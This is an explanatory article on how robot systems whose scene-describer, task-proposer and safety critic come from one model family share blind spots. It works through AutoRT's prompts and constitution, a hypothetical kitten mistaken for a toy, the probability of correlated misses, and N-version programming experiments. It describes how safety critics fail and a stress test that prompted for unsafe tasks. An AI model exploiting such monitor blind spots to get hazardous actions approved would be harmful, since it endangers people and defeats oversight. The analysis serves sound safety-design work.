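# Shared blind spots when one model family perceives, proposes and vets robot tasks

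## How a robot proposes and approves its own tasks

Most robots carry out tasks that people chose in advance, but some research robots choose their own based on their surroundings. One AI model turns a camera image into a written description of the scene, a second model call lists tasks the robot could attempt, and a third accepts or rejects each task under written safety rules. Such a robot needs little human attention, as intended, but its safety depends heavily on the third call. If that call tends to fail in the same cases as the first two, a bad task can pass all three.

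A large language model takes and produces text, and a vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well. Models belong to the same model family if they share a developer, a base model or much of their training, as a language model and a VLM built on it do. The proposer is the model call that lists tasks, and the critic is the call that accepts or rejects them. A false acceptance occurs when the critic accepts a task it should have rejected. Two stages have correlated errors if they fail on the same cases more often than their separate error rates would predict. A checker has a blind spot if it gets some kind of case wrong almost every time, even when asked repeatedly.

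The stages can make correlated errors in two ways. They may receive the same faulty information, in which case even a perfect reasoner at the last stage could approve the wrong task. Or they may reason alike, and so misjudge the same case even when their information is accurate. Telling the two apart requires knowing exactly what each stage receives.

### One episode of AutoRT

AutoRT, a system Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, is old by now but still good to learn from because its paper, *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), includes the prompts (the written instructions that go into each model call). Anyone can therefore check what the models were given.

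Language and image models learn from the internet, but models that control robot arms need recordings of robots performing tasks, which are scarce. To gather this training data, Google DeepMind sent a fleet of wheeled robots, each with one arm and a camera on its head, around offices, kitchens and cafeterias to find their own things to practise on. Ahn and colleagues measured success more by the diversity of the recordings than by how often the robots completed a task, and the prompts reflect that priority.

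An episode is one attempt at one task, and it starts with the robot driving to a destination. AutoRT has a map of each building that stores the position of every detected object with an embedding, a list of numbers produced by a VLM to represent what the object is. Software picks a destination at random from this map, favouring objects that resemble a fixed list of names from earlier projects. The list is mostly office and kitchen items, such as bowls, cups, snack jars and bottles, but it also contains "human", "socket" and "microwave oven", which the safety rules later put off limits.

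Next, before any task exists, the system randomly chooses one of three ways for the robot to act, which Ahn and colleagues call collect policies. In teleoperation, a person steers the arm remotely. In the scripted pick, ordinary code lowers the gripper onto a named object and lifts it. In the third, the robot is controlled by RT-2, a vision-language-action model, which learns to turn images and instructions into movements. The odds depend mainly on how many people are around. With one person for three robots, teleoperation is chosen less than a third of the time.

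The VLM then receives an image from the robot's camera and returns a description of the scene and the names of five objects, such as soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge. The rest of the task-choosing process has no other information about the room, because the image is not passed on.

The proposer is a language model. Its prompt opens with a role (a robot working in an office), continues with the safety rules and a promise to leave out any task that violates them, and then gives the VLM's text. The ending depends on the earlier draw:

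- For teleoperation, the proposer must list ten tasks. The prompt rules out "boring pick and place" and calls for complex, creative and dexterous motions, such as inserting a key into a lock.
- For RT-2, it must again list ten tasks, but only of set types: picking things up, moving one object near another, knocking over, standing upright, opening, closing, and moving an object from one place to another.
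- For the scripted pick, it must list three tasks, each consisting of the word "pick" and an object. This version of the prompt leaves out the description of the room and supplies only the object names.

Next, the critic checks the proposed tasks, a step Ahn and colleagues call affordance filtering. An affordance is something that the robot's body and surroundings allow it to do. The critic's prompt contains a role, the same safety rules, a summary of the three ways of acting, worked examples, and finally the proposed tasks as text. For each task, the critic returns either a way of acting or a reason to reject the task.

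The critic's prompt has no place for the image, the scene description or the object list. In their introduction, Ahn and colleagues say the critic bases its decision on the robot's observations as well as the prompt, but in the printed version it receives only the observations that the proposer wrote into the task. If the proposal is "pick toy", those two words are all the information the critic has about the task and the scene.

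| Input | Proposer, teleoperation or RT-2 | Proposer, scripted pick | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | No | No | No |
| Description of the room | Yes | No | No |
| List of objects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ways of acting | Only the one drawn | Only the one drawn | All three |
| Worked examples with verdicts | No | No | 14 |
| Proposed tasks | Writes them | Writes them | Yes |

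The 14 worked examples matter because both examples and rules influence a language model's output. Five tasks are rejected: a new jug for the water cooler and a door are too heavy, peeling a banana takes two hands, picking up a person could cause injury, and a shadow is not an object. The other nine are approved, but two of them seem to conflict with the rules. In one, the robot waters a plant, although the rules exclude tasks involving living things. In the other, it puts beans into a coffee grinder, which is usually an electrical appliance. The examples also show the critic rewording tasks as it approves them, such as changing pouring a kettle into a plant to "water the plants". The robot may therefore attempt something slightly different from what the proposer wrote.

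Finally, the software draws one task at random from those that the critic has matched to the chosen way of acting. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, teleoperation had been chosen. The critic assigned two of the five proposals to teleoperation and two to RT-2, and rejected the other because it needed two arms, so the software drew from the two teleoperation tasks. When the scripted pick is in control, the code looks up the named object's position and ends the episode if it cannot find one. Afterwards, another model scores how much the recording differs from earlier data, but it does not assess whether the task was sensible to approve.

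### The robot constitution

Ahn and colleagues call the safety rules a robot constitution. They did not fine-tune the language model (train it further for this job), so the constitution influences it only as text in a prompt.

The foundational rules adapt the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. The robot may not injure a human being (F1). It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with F1 (F2). It must obey people, unless that conflicts with F1 or F2 (F3). Asimov's first law also forbids letting a person come to harm through inaction. Ahn and colleagues dropped that clause because their robots could do so little and they did not want to bias the robots towards inaction. They also moved self-protection above obedience because they considered requests that would damage the robot the more pressing problem.

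Under the narrower safety rules, the robot must not attempt tasks involving humans, animals or other living things (S1), or interact with sharp objects such as knives (S2) or electrical ones such as computers (S3). The paper's main text says the rules also discourage handling fragile objects, but none of the printed rules mentions them.

The embodiment rules describe the robot's body. The robot should not try to lift anything heavier than a book (E1), and it has only one arm, so it cannot do things like open a bottle (E2). The last slot, G1, is empty by default but can hold a command from a person, for example to collect gardening tasks.

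Some of these rules are easy to apply from a task's text alone. A task that mentions a knife breaks S2 whatever the room looks like. Others depend on facts that the text may well leave out. Whether "pick up the box" breaks E1 depends on what is in the box, and whether an arm movement could injure someone depends on who is standing nearby. For these rules, the critic has to guess from what boxes and offices are usually like. In addition to the constitution, AutoRT had human supervisors, force limits and stop buttons. Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) states that prompting and self-critique cannot guarantee safety.

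### Which models did the work

Ahn and colleagues never name the language model that proposed and vetted AutoRT's tasks, so readers must partly infer how far the system relied on a single model family. They do name two VLMs for scene description, PaLI and FlexCap. They passed each VLM's descriptions of 70 scenes through the same language-model prompts and found that both led to more varied tasks than earlier hand-designed datasets contained.

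They also don't settle whether the proposer and the critic were the same model. In the paper, "another prompted LLM" does the filtering, but the same passage likens this step to a model critiquing its own output. On the project page, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues also describe both a critique by another language model and "self-reflection". Most likely, both roles used one language model with different prompts, since the paper mentions no second one and the comparison with self-critique would otherwise be strange. The inference that this model shares a lineage with the VLMs is weaker still. It assumes that Google DeepMind used Google's own models throughout, which is probable, but a shared developer is the weakest basis for treating models as one family. AutoRT is therefore firm evidence about how information passes between stages, but much weaker evidence about stages that reason alike.

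### Scale

AutoRT collected about 77,000 episodes over seven months in four buildings, covering more than 6,650 different instructions. Ahn and colleagues report 53 robots in total (Google DeepMind announced 52), with a little over 20 running at once at the peak. One person supervised three to five mobile robots or up to eight stationary ones.

Of the three ways of acting, the scripted pick produced about 95% of the data, with 73,293 episodes and a 21% success rate. Teleoperation accounted for 3,060 episodes and succeeded in 82% of them. RT-2 succeeded in only 4.7% of its 936 episodes, which is partly why Ahn and colleagues ran it less. For the scripted pick, the language model that proposes tasks receives only a short list of object names. If the fleet used the printed prompts throughout, that list was the model's only information about the room in the great majority of episodes. A person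 watching several robots at once may notice what the list leaves out, but cannot study every scene closely.

### The arrangement in 2026

Google DeepMind has since moved most of these jobs into one model. An intermediate step was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, released in September 2025 alongside a separate action model (Google DeepMind, 2025). It was a VLM that wrote multi-step plans and called digital tools. ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning, or reasoning about physical space and objects.) Version 1.6 followed, and then Gemini Robotics ER 2, released on 30 July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model that can control a whole humanoid.

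According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), a person gives an instruction, and ER 2 observes the room, works out the steps, directs the action model through them and tracks progress until the task is done. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that developers stream video, audio or text into ER 2 and register the action model or a set of navigation commands as tools it can call. In their demonstration, ER 2 operates Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack in response to a conversational request.

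ER 2 also judges whether a task succeeded or failed. It uses raw video, where earlier versions used still images, so it can detect a spill or a slip halfway through. Hansen and Xu report 91.3% accuracy at finding when a key event occurs, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Accuracy was 57.4% on the harder job of sorting video frames into five levels of progress, which they say is better than competing frontier models.

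The same model also monitors safety. In Google's tests, ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. Parada also introduces a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that tests the reasoning model on tasks close to what the critic used to do, namely refusing unsafe tool calls, predicting whether a task is possible, and asking for human help when uncertain.

AutoRT used a VLM to describe the scene, one language-model call to propose tasks, and another to vet them and match them to a way of acting. ER 2 can do all of this, and can also check the outcome and trigger a stop. Combining these jobs removes one weakness of AutoRT, whose safety check relied on a short text description of the scene, because ER 2 has access to the video when it judges whether an action is safe. But the same trained network now perceives, plans and judges, so a flaw in how it interprets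 a scene can affect all three.

Another difference is that AutoRT generated its own tasks, whereas ER 2 normally takes its goal from a person and proposes only the steps. Google DeepMind still uses self-generated tasks in SIMA 2, an agent that acts in video games and other virtual worlds. Gemini models both create new tasks for it and score its attempts, according to Digital Watch's *Embodied AI steps forward with DeepMind’s SIMA 2 research preview*.

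Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as ER 2's base model and the Gemini 3.5 training datasets, plus additional embodied-reasoning data, as its training material. A developer who added Gemini 3.5 Flash as an outside critic would therefore be checking ER 2 with the model it was built on. The action model has the same developer and carries the Gemini name, but Parada's announcement does not identify its base model.

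*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a more capable version of the action model on 10 November 2026. Separate models still handle reasoning and movement. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, a Gemini Robotics ER model tracked the workflow while version 2.5 controlled a humanoid's hands and arms, with a 96% success rate at picking and packing (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026).

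In the model card, Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on ER 2 for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the ability of the company's robotics models to stop for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. Neither launch post describes a separate critic like AutoRT's, so a developer who wants an independent check on ER 2's decisions has to build one.

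## How one mistake can pass every stage

Suppose a kitten wanders into an office where AutoRT is running and falls asleep on the floor among some plastic toys. The VLM describes a floor with toys on it and lists "toy" as one of its five objects. The proposer, which has only this text, suggests "pick toy". The critic has only the task, and accepts it. Rule S1 forbids tasks involving living things, but "pick toy" doesn't mention any.

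The kitten is invented, but the setting is realistic. Ahn and colleagues gathered over 100 random objects, including plastic toys, and scattered some around the buildings each day to give the robots more variety. One task generated from PaLI's scene descriptions was "Pick up a toy from the floor". The worked examples in the critic's prompt assign "Pick toy" to RT-2 and "grab the teddy bear" to the scripted pick.

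Current models would rarely make this mistake with a clear photograph. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images. The recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, almost always detected and recognised the relevant objects and seldom invented any. But the images were film stills and ordinary photographs, not frames from a moving robot. A fleet that runs tens of thousands of episodes will also encounter some rare cases.

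The kitten could get past the critic in four ways. The critic may have the same faulty information as the proposer, its training may lead it to misread the same image, it may follow the same incomplete rules, or the image may be one that any model would get wrong. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unfixed.

### Shared evidence

AutoRT's critic never receives the image, which contains everything that distinguishes the kitten from a toy. The rules allow the robot to pick up a toy, so the critic is right to accept "pick toy" given the information it has. A much more capable critic from another company would also accept the task, and so would a careful person who saw only the task list.

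Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the scene description and the language model may be an information bottleneck, and warn that hallucinated objects, unfamiliar environments and motion blur can "introduce and propagate failures in the system".

The obvious fix is to give the critic the image. It might then recognise the kitten, in which case S1 would apply. Even a more cautious description, such as "a small furry object, possibly a toy", would help because it would show the critic that the object might not be a toy.

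If the image is poor, though, giving the critic a copy passes the problem on. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, took pictures whose subject a VLM could recognise and gradually degraded them with blur, noise, compression and lower resolution. In some cases the model stopped recognising the subject. They also cite earlier work in which VLMs rarely flagged degraded medical images, even when asked to, and gave inaccurate diagnoses. A critic may therefore not notice that its image is too blurred to use. It needs a new image, taken once the robot has stopped moving. Gemini Robotics ER 2 receives video, which also helps because a kitten that is blurred in one frame may be sharp in the next.

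### Shared weights and training

Now suppose the critic gets a sharp image but is the same VLM that wrote the description. The same weights process the same pixels, so the answer may well be "toy" again. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) shows how repeatable such errors can be. Six models each attempted the same path-following puzzles three times, and each answer was a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of one model both failed, they produced the identical wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model, which is too often to be chance given how many sequences are possible.

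A critic with different weights may still share components with the model it checks. A typical VLM has an image encoder, which cuts the picture into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers and the question to produce an answer. Developers often build on existing components, so two VLMs with different names can contain closely related encoders or the same language model. They may also have learned from much of the same web data.

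**Image encoders.** Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Grid2Matrix*. They showed VLMs grids of coloured squares and trained a probe, a small separate network, to recover the colours from the encoder's output alone. For Qwen3-VL, the probe did worst at certain fixed positions in the image, whatever the size of the grid. These positions were largely the same in the encoders used by the smaller and larger versions of Qwen3-VL, which both belong to the SigLIP 2 series and share pretraining data. Many of the weak positions already existed in the original SigLIP 2 encoder. Later training raised the probe's accuracy on a 48-by-48 grid from 58% to 72%, but some weak positions remained. InternVL3.5, which has a different encoder, had different weak positions.

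Two critics with SigLIP 2 encoders could therefore miss the same small detail. But a kitten is much larger than one square of a 48-by-48 grid, and the full models failed on far coarser grids than their encoders did. Qwen3-VL's answers were barely better than guessing on a 12-by-12 grid, although the probe could still recover every square of a 32-by-32 grid.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with ordinary photographs. They asked two older models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects. When an answer was wrong, they used a probe to check whether the model's internal representation of the image supported the right one. It did in an estimated 84% of LLaVA's errors and 70% of Qwen's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61%. Missing visual information therefore accounts for at most 39% of the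 errors in either model. If that holds more widely, shared encoders cannot be the main reason that VLMs make the same mistakes. The encoder's output may well distinguish a kitten from a toy even when the language model answers "toy".

**Language models.** Several VLMs can also share a language model, where most of those errors arise. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) compares pairs of VLMs that have the same language model but different encoders, such as Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. In each pair, the attention heads (units that select which parts of the input to use) that retrieve visual information were in similar places in both models. This makes shared errors plausible, but similar heads need not produce the same wrong answers.

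**Training methods.** VLMs can also fail to use the same images even when they share no components. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that the question was about and measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, the probabilities hardly changed for 40% to 97% of the questions, and these tended to be the same questions for different models. The rank correlation between models, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, averaged 0.51 within families and 0.37 across them. Most of the encoders differed, and their outputs did reflect the blur. On one set of such images, probes could tell blurred from clean versions 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' top answers changed in only 2% to 11% of cases.

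Zhang attributes the agreement across families to a common style of pretraining, in which encoders learn to match images with captions. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training, and some questions may be easy to answer without the image. Ignoring the image isn't always a mistake either. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL made fewer errors on the questions where blurring the image had the least effect.

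Models trained on similar pictures can acquire the same expectations. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five VLMs had to say whether an animal had four legs. They were always right about ordinary animals, but their average accuracy fell to 25% on unusual ones, such as a puma with five legs. *What's in Common?* (2025) reports that models hallucinate more when a scene contains similar objects, possibly because they rely on which objects appeared together in training. In *From Head to Tail* (2025), objects that were rare in the training data accounted for most failures on two benchmarks.

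The kitten example combines these problems, because toys often appear with other toys and kittens seldom appear on office floors. The evidence that overlapping training data causes *shared* errors is still indirect, because none of these results comes from training otherwise identical models on separate data and comparing their mistakes.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that VLMs generally organise information more alike as their capacity grows, although the similarity is much weaker under stricter measures. But similarity scores are a poor guide to shared errors. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models, networks with random weights scored as more similar than trained ones (0.86 against 0.61), so part of the similarity comes from architecture rather than what the models have learned.

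To stop mistakes from passing this way, the critic would need a different encoder, a different language model and, as far as possible, different training data. Choosing a different brand doesn't guarantee any of these. Such differences can help, though. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that errors on college-level questions have a low correlation between VLMs with different architectures and a high correlation between those with the same architecture.

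### Shared rules and examples

Suppose instead that the VLM outputs "a small furry object, either a soft toy or an animal". S1 covers animals, but no printed rule covers something that *might* be an animal. The proposer can suggest "pick up the soft toy or animal", and the critic, which has the same rules, has no instruction to reject a task because of doubt. Its worked examples point towards acceptance, since they include approvals for a toy and a teddy bear but no rejection for uncertainty.

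A new critic from an unrelated family could still reject the task without being told to. But if it follows the prompt closely, it will inherit the prompt's gap. The printed rules also don't mention heat or chemicals, so a pan of hot oil or an open bottle of bleach falls only under the general rules against injuring people and damaging the robot. One of the approved examples has the robot pour from a kettle into a plant and includes no check for whether the water is hot.

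Closing this route means changing the text. The constitution could require the robot to leave an object alone, or ask a person, if it might be alive, and a worked example could show the critic applying that rule. Having different people write the rules for the proposer and the critic would also help, since one author's oversight would then be less likely to appear in both. But a better rule could not have saved the kitten in the original story, because by the time the critic received "pick toy", nothing in the text indicated that the object might be alive.

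### Cases that are hard for any model

In the final case, the critic has a clear image, good rules and no training in common with the VLM, but the kitten is curled up in poor light between two plush cats, with its face hidden. Most models would probably get this wrong, and so might many people.

Some inputs seem to be hard for any model that receives them. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, trained a small classifier to predict, without seeing their answers, which questions about photographs three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would get wrong. Given one question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, the classifier could identify the failure about 80% of the time. However, the classifier worked from the internal state of another VLM, a small Qwen3-VL, so it may partly have picked up weaknesses that VLMs share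 through training.

The type of mistake also depends more on the task than on the model. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analyses 8,573 failures by 24 models. The cause of a failure was almost unrelated to which model failed. On tasks that at least five models failed, the cause was the same for a median of 80% of those models. Claude Opus 5 assigned all the causes, so some of this agreement could come from how it labels failures.

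*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports 823 skin images that every tested model misclassified. Randomly reshuffling the errors produced only about 0 to 3 such images. This shows that errors don't fall evenly across images, but not whether the images were ambiguous or training misled every model. The paper allows for both explanations. Such cases seem much rarer in everyday photographs. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 VLMs on about 20,000 questions, and all 17 answered incorrectly on 1.1% of them.

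A case that is hard for every current model may still be easy for a person. *LAION-C* (2025) compares the mistakes of people and vision models on distorted images, using a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The scores were only 0.15 to 0.45, so a human supervisor might well recognise the kitten. If people cannot identify it from the image either, the robot needs other evidence, such as a view from another angle, a few seconds of video in which the kitten moves, or a thermal camera. Without such evidence, it should leave the object alone.

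### A hazard that every stage recognised

The remedies change if the VLM identifies the kitten correctly but the language models misjudge the danger. Suppose the VLM reports a kitten asleep in a cardboard box, the proposer suggests "push the box with the sleeping kitten under the desk", and the critic accepts. Both language models treat this as a task about a light box that needs only one arm. They already have the facts they need to apply S1, so the image would add little. A critic from another family might reject the task given the same text, though changing the model family would not help with "pick toy".

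Ahn and colleagues report a real case that comes close. In a test where the proposer's prompt asked for unsafe tasks, the robot faced a fire extinguisher, which the proposer named correctly. The critic rejected picking it up because it was too heavy, but accepted rotating it to check its label, as did a version of the critic without the constitution. Whether they were wrong is debatable, since rotating is not lifting, but a one-armed robot could knock over a heavy pressurised cylinder. If this was a mistake, it lay in the judgement or the rules rather than in identifying the object, which the task text already named.

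Vo and colleagues give an example of a VLM recognizing a species but getting a fact about it wrong. The model confirmed that a picture showed a pale tussock moth, which is native to Asia and Europe, but placed its origin on the East Coast of North America.

A language model can share a VLM's errors even though it never receives an image. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a Llama 3.2 vision model with a related text-only Llama 3.1 model on multiple-choice questions. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. If a robot's scene describer and critic were as closely related as these two models, the critic could inherit the describer's errors of perception and also repeat its errors of judgement.

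An investigator can often locate the fault by correcting the description and rerunning the later stages. If the critic then rejects the task, the original fault was in the evidence. If it still accepts a task that plainly mentions the kitten, the fault is in its reasoning or rules.

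## How much protection a second check adds

Google DeepMind compares the safety framework for its Gemini-controlled robots to a stack of Swiss cheese slices. The slices are semantic, physical and operational safeguards, and "No single slice is a perfect barrier". A hazard causes an accident only if it passes through a hole in every slice, so a second slice adds almost no protection if its holes are in the same places as the first's. The protection lost to overlapping holes can be calculated with basic probability.

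### The chance that both checks miss

Suppose two critics vet a robot's proposed tasks and either can reject a task, so a hazardous one gets through only if both accept it. Some hazards are harder to catch than others, so each critic has a different miss rate for each hazardous task, which is how often it would accept that task if asked many times. Call the two critics' miss rates for a given task a and b. If the critics answer separately, both miss that task with probability a × b.

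The overall chance is the average of a × b across all hazards. This usually differs from multiplying the two average miss rates, and statisticians call the difference the covariance of a and b:

chance that both miss = (average of a × average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if the two critics tend to do badly on the same cases, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. Suppose each critic misses 2% of easy hazards and 18% of hard ones, and half of all hazards are easy and half are hard. Each critic then misses 10% overall, so if their misses were independent, 1% of hazards would get past both. But both miss 0.04% of the easy hazards and 3.24% of the hard ones, which averages 1.64%. The covariance is the extra 0.64 percentage points.

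A "case" here includes any description or image the critics share, so shared evidence and shared reasoning can both raise the covariance. The covariance measures how much protection is lost, but not how much of that loss comes from each cause.

A shared blind spot weakens a second check far more than moderate differences in how hard hazards are to detect. If 1,000 of 100,000 proposals are hazardous and each critic misses 10% of hazards, one critic lets 100 through. A second critic whose misses are independent catches 90 of those, leaving 10, or 1 in 10,000 proposals.

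Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 hazards are in a blind spot that both critics share. If each critic still misses 100 in total, it misses 50 of the other 950, or about 5.3%. The second critic catches about 47 of the 50 that the first missed outside the blind spot, but none of the 50 inside it, so about 53 get past both. This is roughly 1 in 1,900 proposals, more than five times as many as independence predicts. A third critic with the same blind spot would catch only two or three more.

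| Critics | Hazards let through if misses are independent | Hazards let through with a 5% common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 proposals | 1 in 1,000 proposals |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,995 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2,000 |

The first row is the same in both columns, so nobody could discover the blind spot by measuring each critic's miss rate separately.

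### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Early advocates of the method expected the programs to fail independently because the teams worked independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this doesn't follow. They imagined choosing programmers at random from a large population, and defined an input's difficulty as the proportion of the population's programs that would fail on it. Because both programs in a pair come from the same population, a equals b on every input. Their covariance is therefore the variance of the difficulty, which cannot be negative and is zero only if every input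 is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses, but they do so in 26%, because one tail makes it more likely that the condition favours tails. Similarly, when one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

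The difference is small for coins but can be very large for reliable software. In one hypothetical case, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and even on the hardest inputs only a tenth of the programs fail. A single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. A vote among five programs would reduce this rate more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent, but in this case it reduces it only about 100-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

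Adding voters can even make a wrong majority more likely, as it does when 60% of programs fail on some input. By contrast, adding a critic with a veto never lets an additional hazard through, although it may block more harmless tasks.

Eckhardt and Lee's model fits a robot that sends the same prompt to the same critic twice. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to software versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so a and b can differ on the same input and their covariance can be negative.

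In a variant of the earlier example, half of the hazards are hard to see, and the other half are easy to see but hard to reason about. One critic has excellent vision and misses 2% of the first kind and 18% of the second. The other reasons well but sees poorly, so its rates are reversed. Each critic still misses 10% of hazards overall, but together they miss 0.36% of each kind (2% × 18%), which is less than the 1% that independence would give.

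Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) write in *Modelling software design diversity* that there seems to be no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance for actual programs and got a positive value from one data set and a negative value from another that was rather contrived. But different methods can help even when the covariance is positive. If two methods are equally good on average, a pair that uses both will on average do at least as well as a pair that uses one of them twice.

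It matters that the two critics are equally good. Suppose the second critic misses 30% of every kind of hazard. Its misses have no covariance with the first critic's, so together they let through 10% × 30%, or 3%, of hazards. Two critics like the first let through 1.64%, even though their misses are positively correlated. A developer who replaces a strong critic with a weak one from an unrelated family could reduce protection.

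### Testing independence with 27 programs

The best-known test of the independence assumption is a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another, but they could use any reference books.

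Each student received fifteen sets of example data for debugging. A finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on one million further inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

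Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the least reliable was right on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent (the reported test statistic implies about 126). On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for only one of the two possible arrangements. This error made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so attending different universities did not prevent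 such overlaps.

The experiment angered supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent the method, and three of his former students. They called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment in which six versions had contained 82 faults before acceptance, only two of which were identical.

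Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered each point:

- Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment that had published one.
- The 200 tests were an entry requirement, and the students had already tested their own work.
- Both tasks were small by industrial standards. UCLA's specification was longer mainly because it told programmers which algorithms to use, which left less room for diversity.
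- Counting identical faults misses the point, because quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. UCLA had not reported how often that happened.

They accepted that using students was a limitation, though all these experiments shared it. It isn't obvious that professionals would have done better. The faults of one participant with more than ten years' experience correlated with those of a student who had none.

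The reply's strongest point is that other researchers had since found the same thing. A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. That makes it hard to blame the result on Knight and Leveson's methods, but how much the failures overlap could still vary greatly between tasks.

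Extra versions can still help. Groups of three programs that voted failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for single programs. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of these groups were less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee that any particular system will be more reliable.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI models as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Forty-eight of the programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million inputs, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

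Voting also reduced failures here, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. The average fell only about threefold, even though the programs came from several developers.

The two teams disagree about what caused the shared faults. Knight and Leveson thought that none of those they examined came from the specification, which an earlier project had debugged. Ron and colleagues traced most of theirs to hard or ambiguous parts of the same specification. If Ron and colleagues are right, critics from different developers could also fail together wherever the robot constitution they all follow is unclear.

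### Asking the critic again

The cheapest second check is another call to the same model. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens when an answer must pass several such checks in a row. Each wrong answer has its own probability a of fooling the checker, and this varies from one answer to another. An answer with probability a survives k checks with probability a<sup>k</sup>, so the proportion of wrong answers that survive, m, is the average of a<sup>k</sup> over all of them. If p is the proportion of answers that were correct to begin with, and the checker never rejects a correct one, then:

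proportion of accepted answers that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p) × m)

In Han's main example, half of the answers are wrong before checking, and the checker accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. If the checks were independent, only 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. Han instead assumes a correlation of 0.3 between any two verdicts on the same wrong answer, which raises the figure about twentyfold, to 4.7%. Five more checks reduce it only to 1.8%.

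The gains shrink because each check removes the errors that are easiest to catch. In this example, the first check accepts 30% of wrong answers, the second accepts 51% of those that remain, and the fifth accepts 74%. The checker hasn't changed, but by the fifth check most of the remaining wrong answers are ones it tends to accept.

If some wrong answers pass every check, they also limit how accurate the accepted answers can be. Suppose half of the answers are wrong and a tenth of the wrong ones always pass. Then at most 91% of the accepted answers can be correct, no matter how many checks are added. The 5% blind spot in the earlier robot example has the same effect, which is why the figures in the table stop improving at 1 in 2,000.

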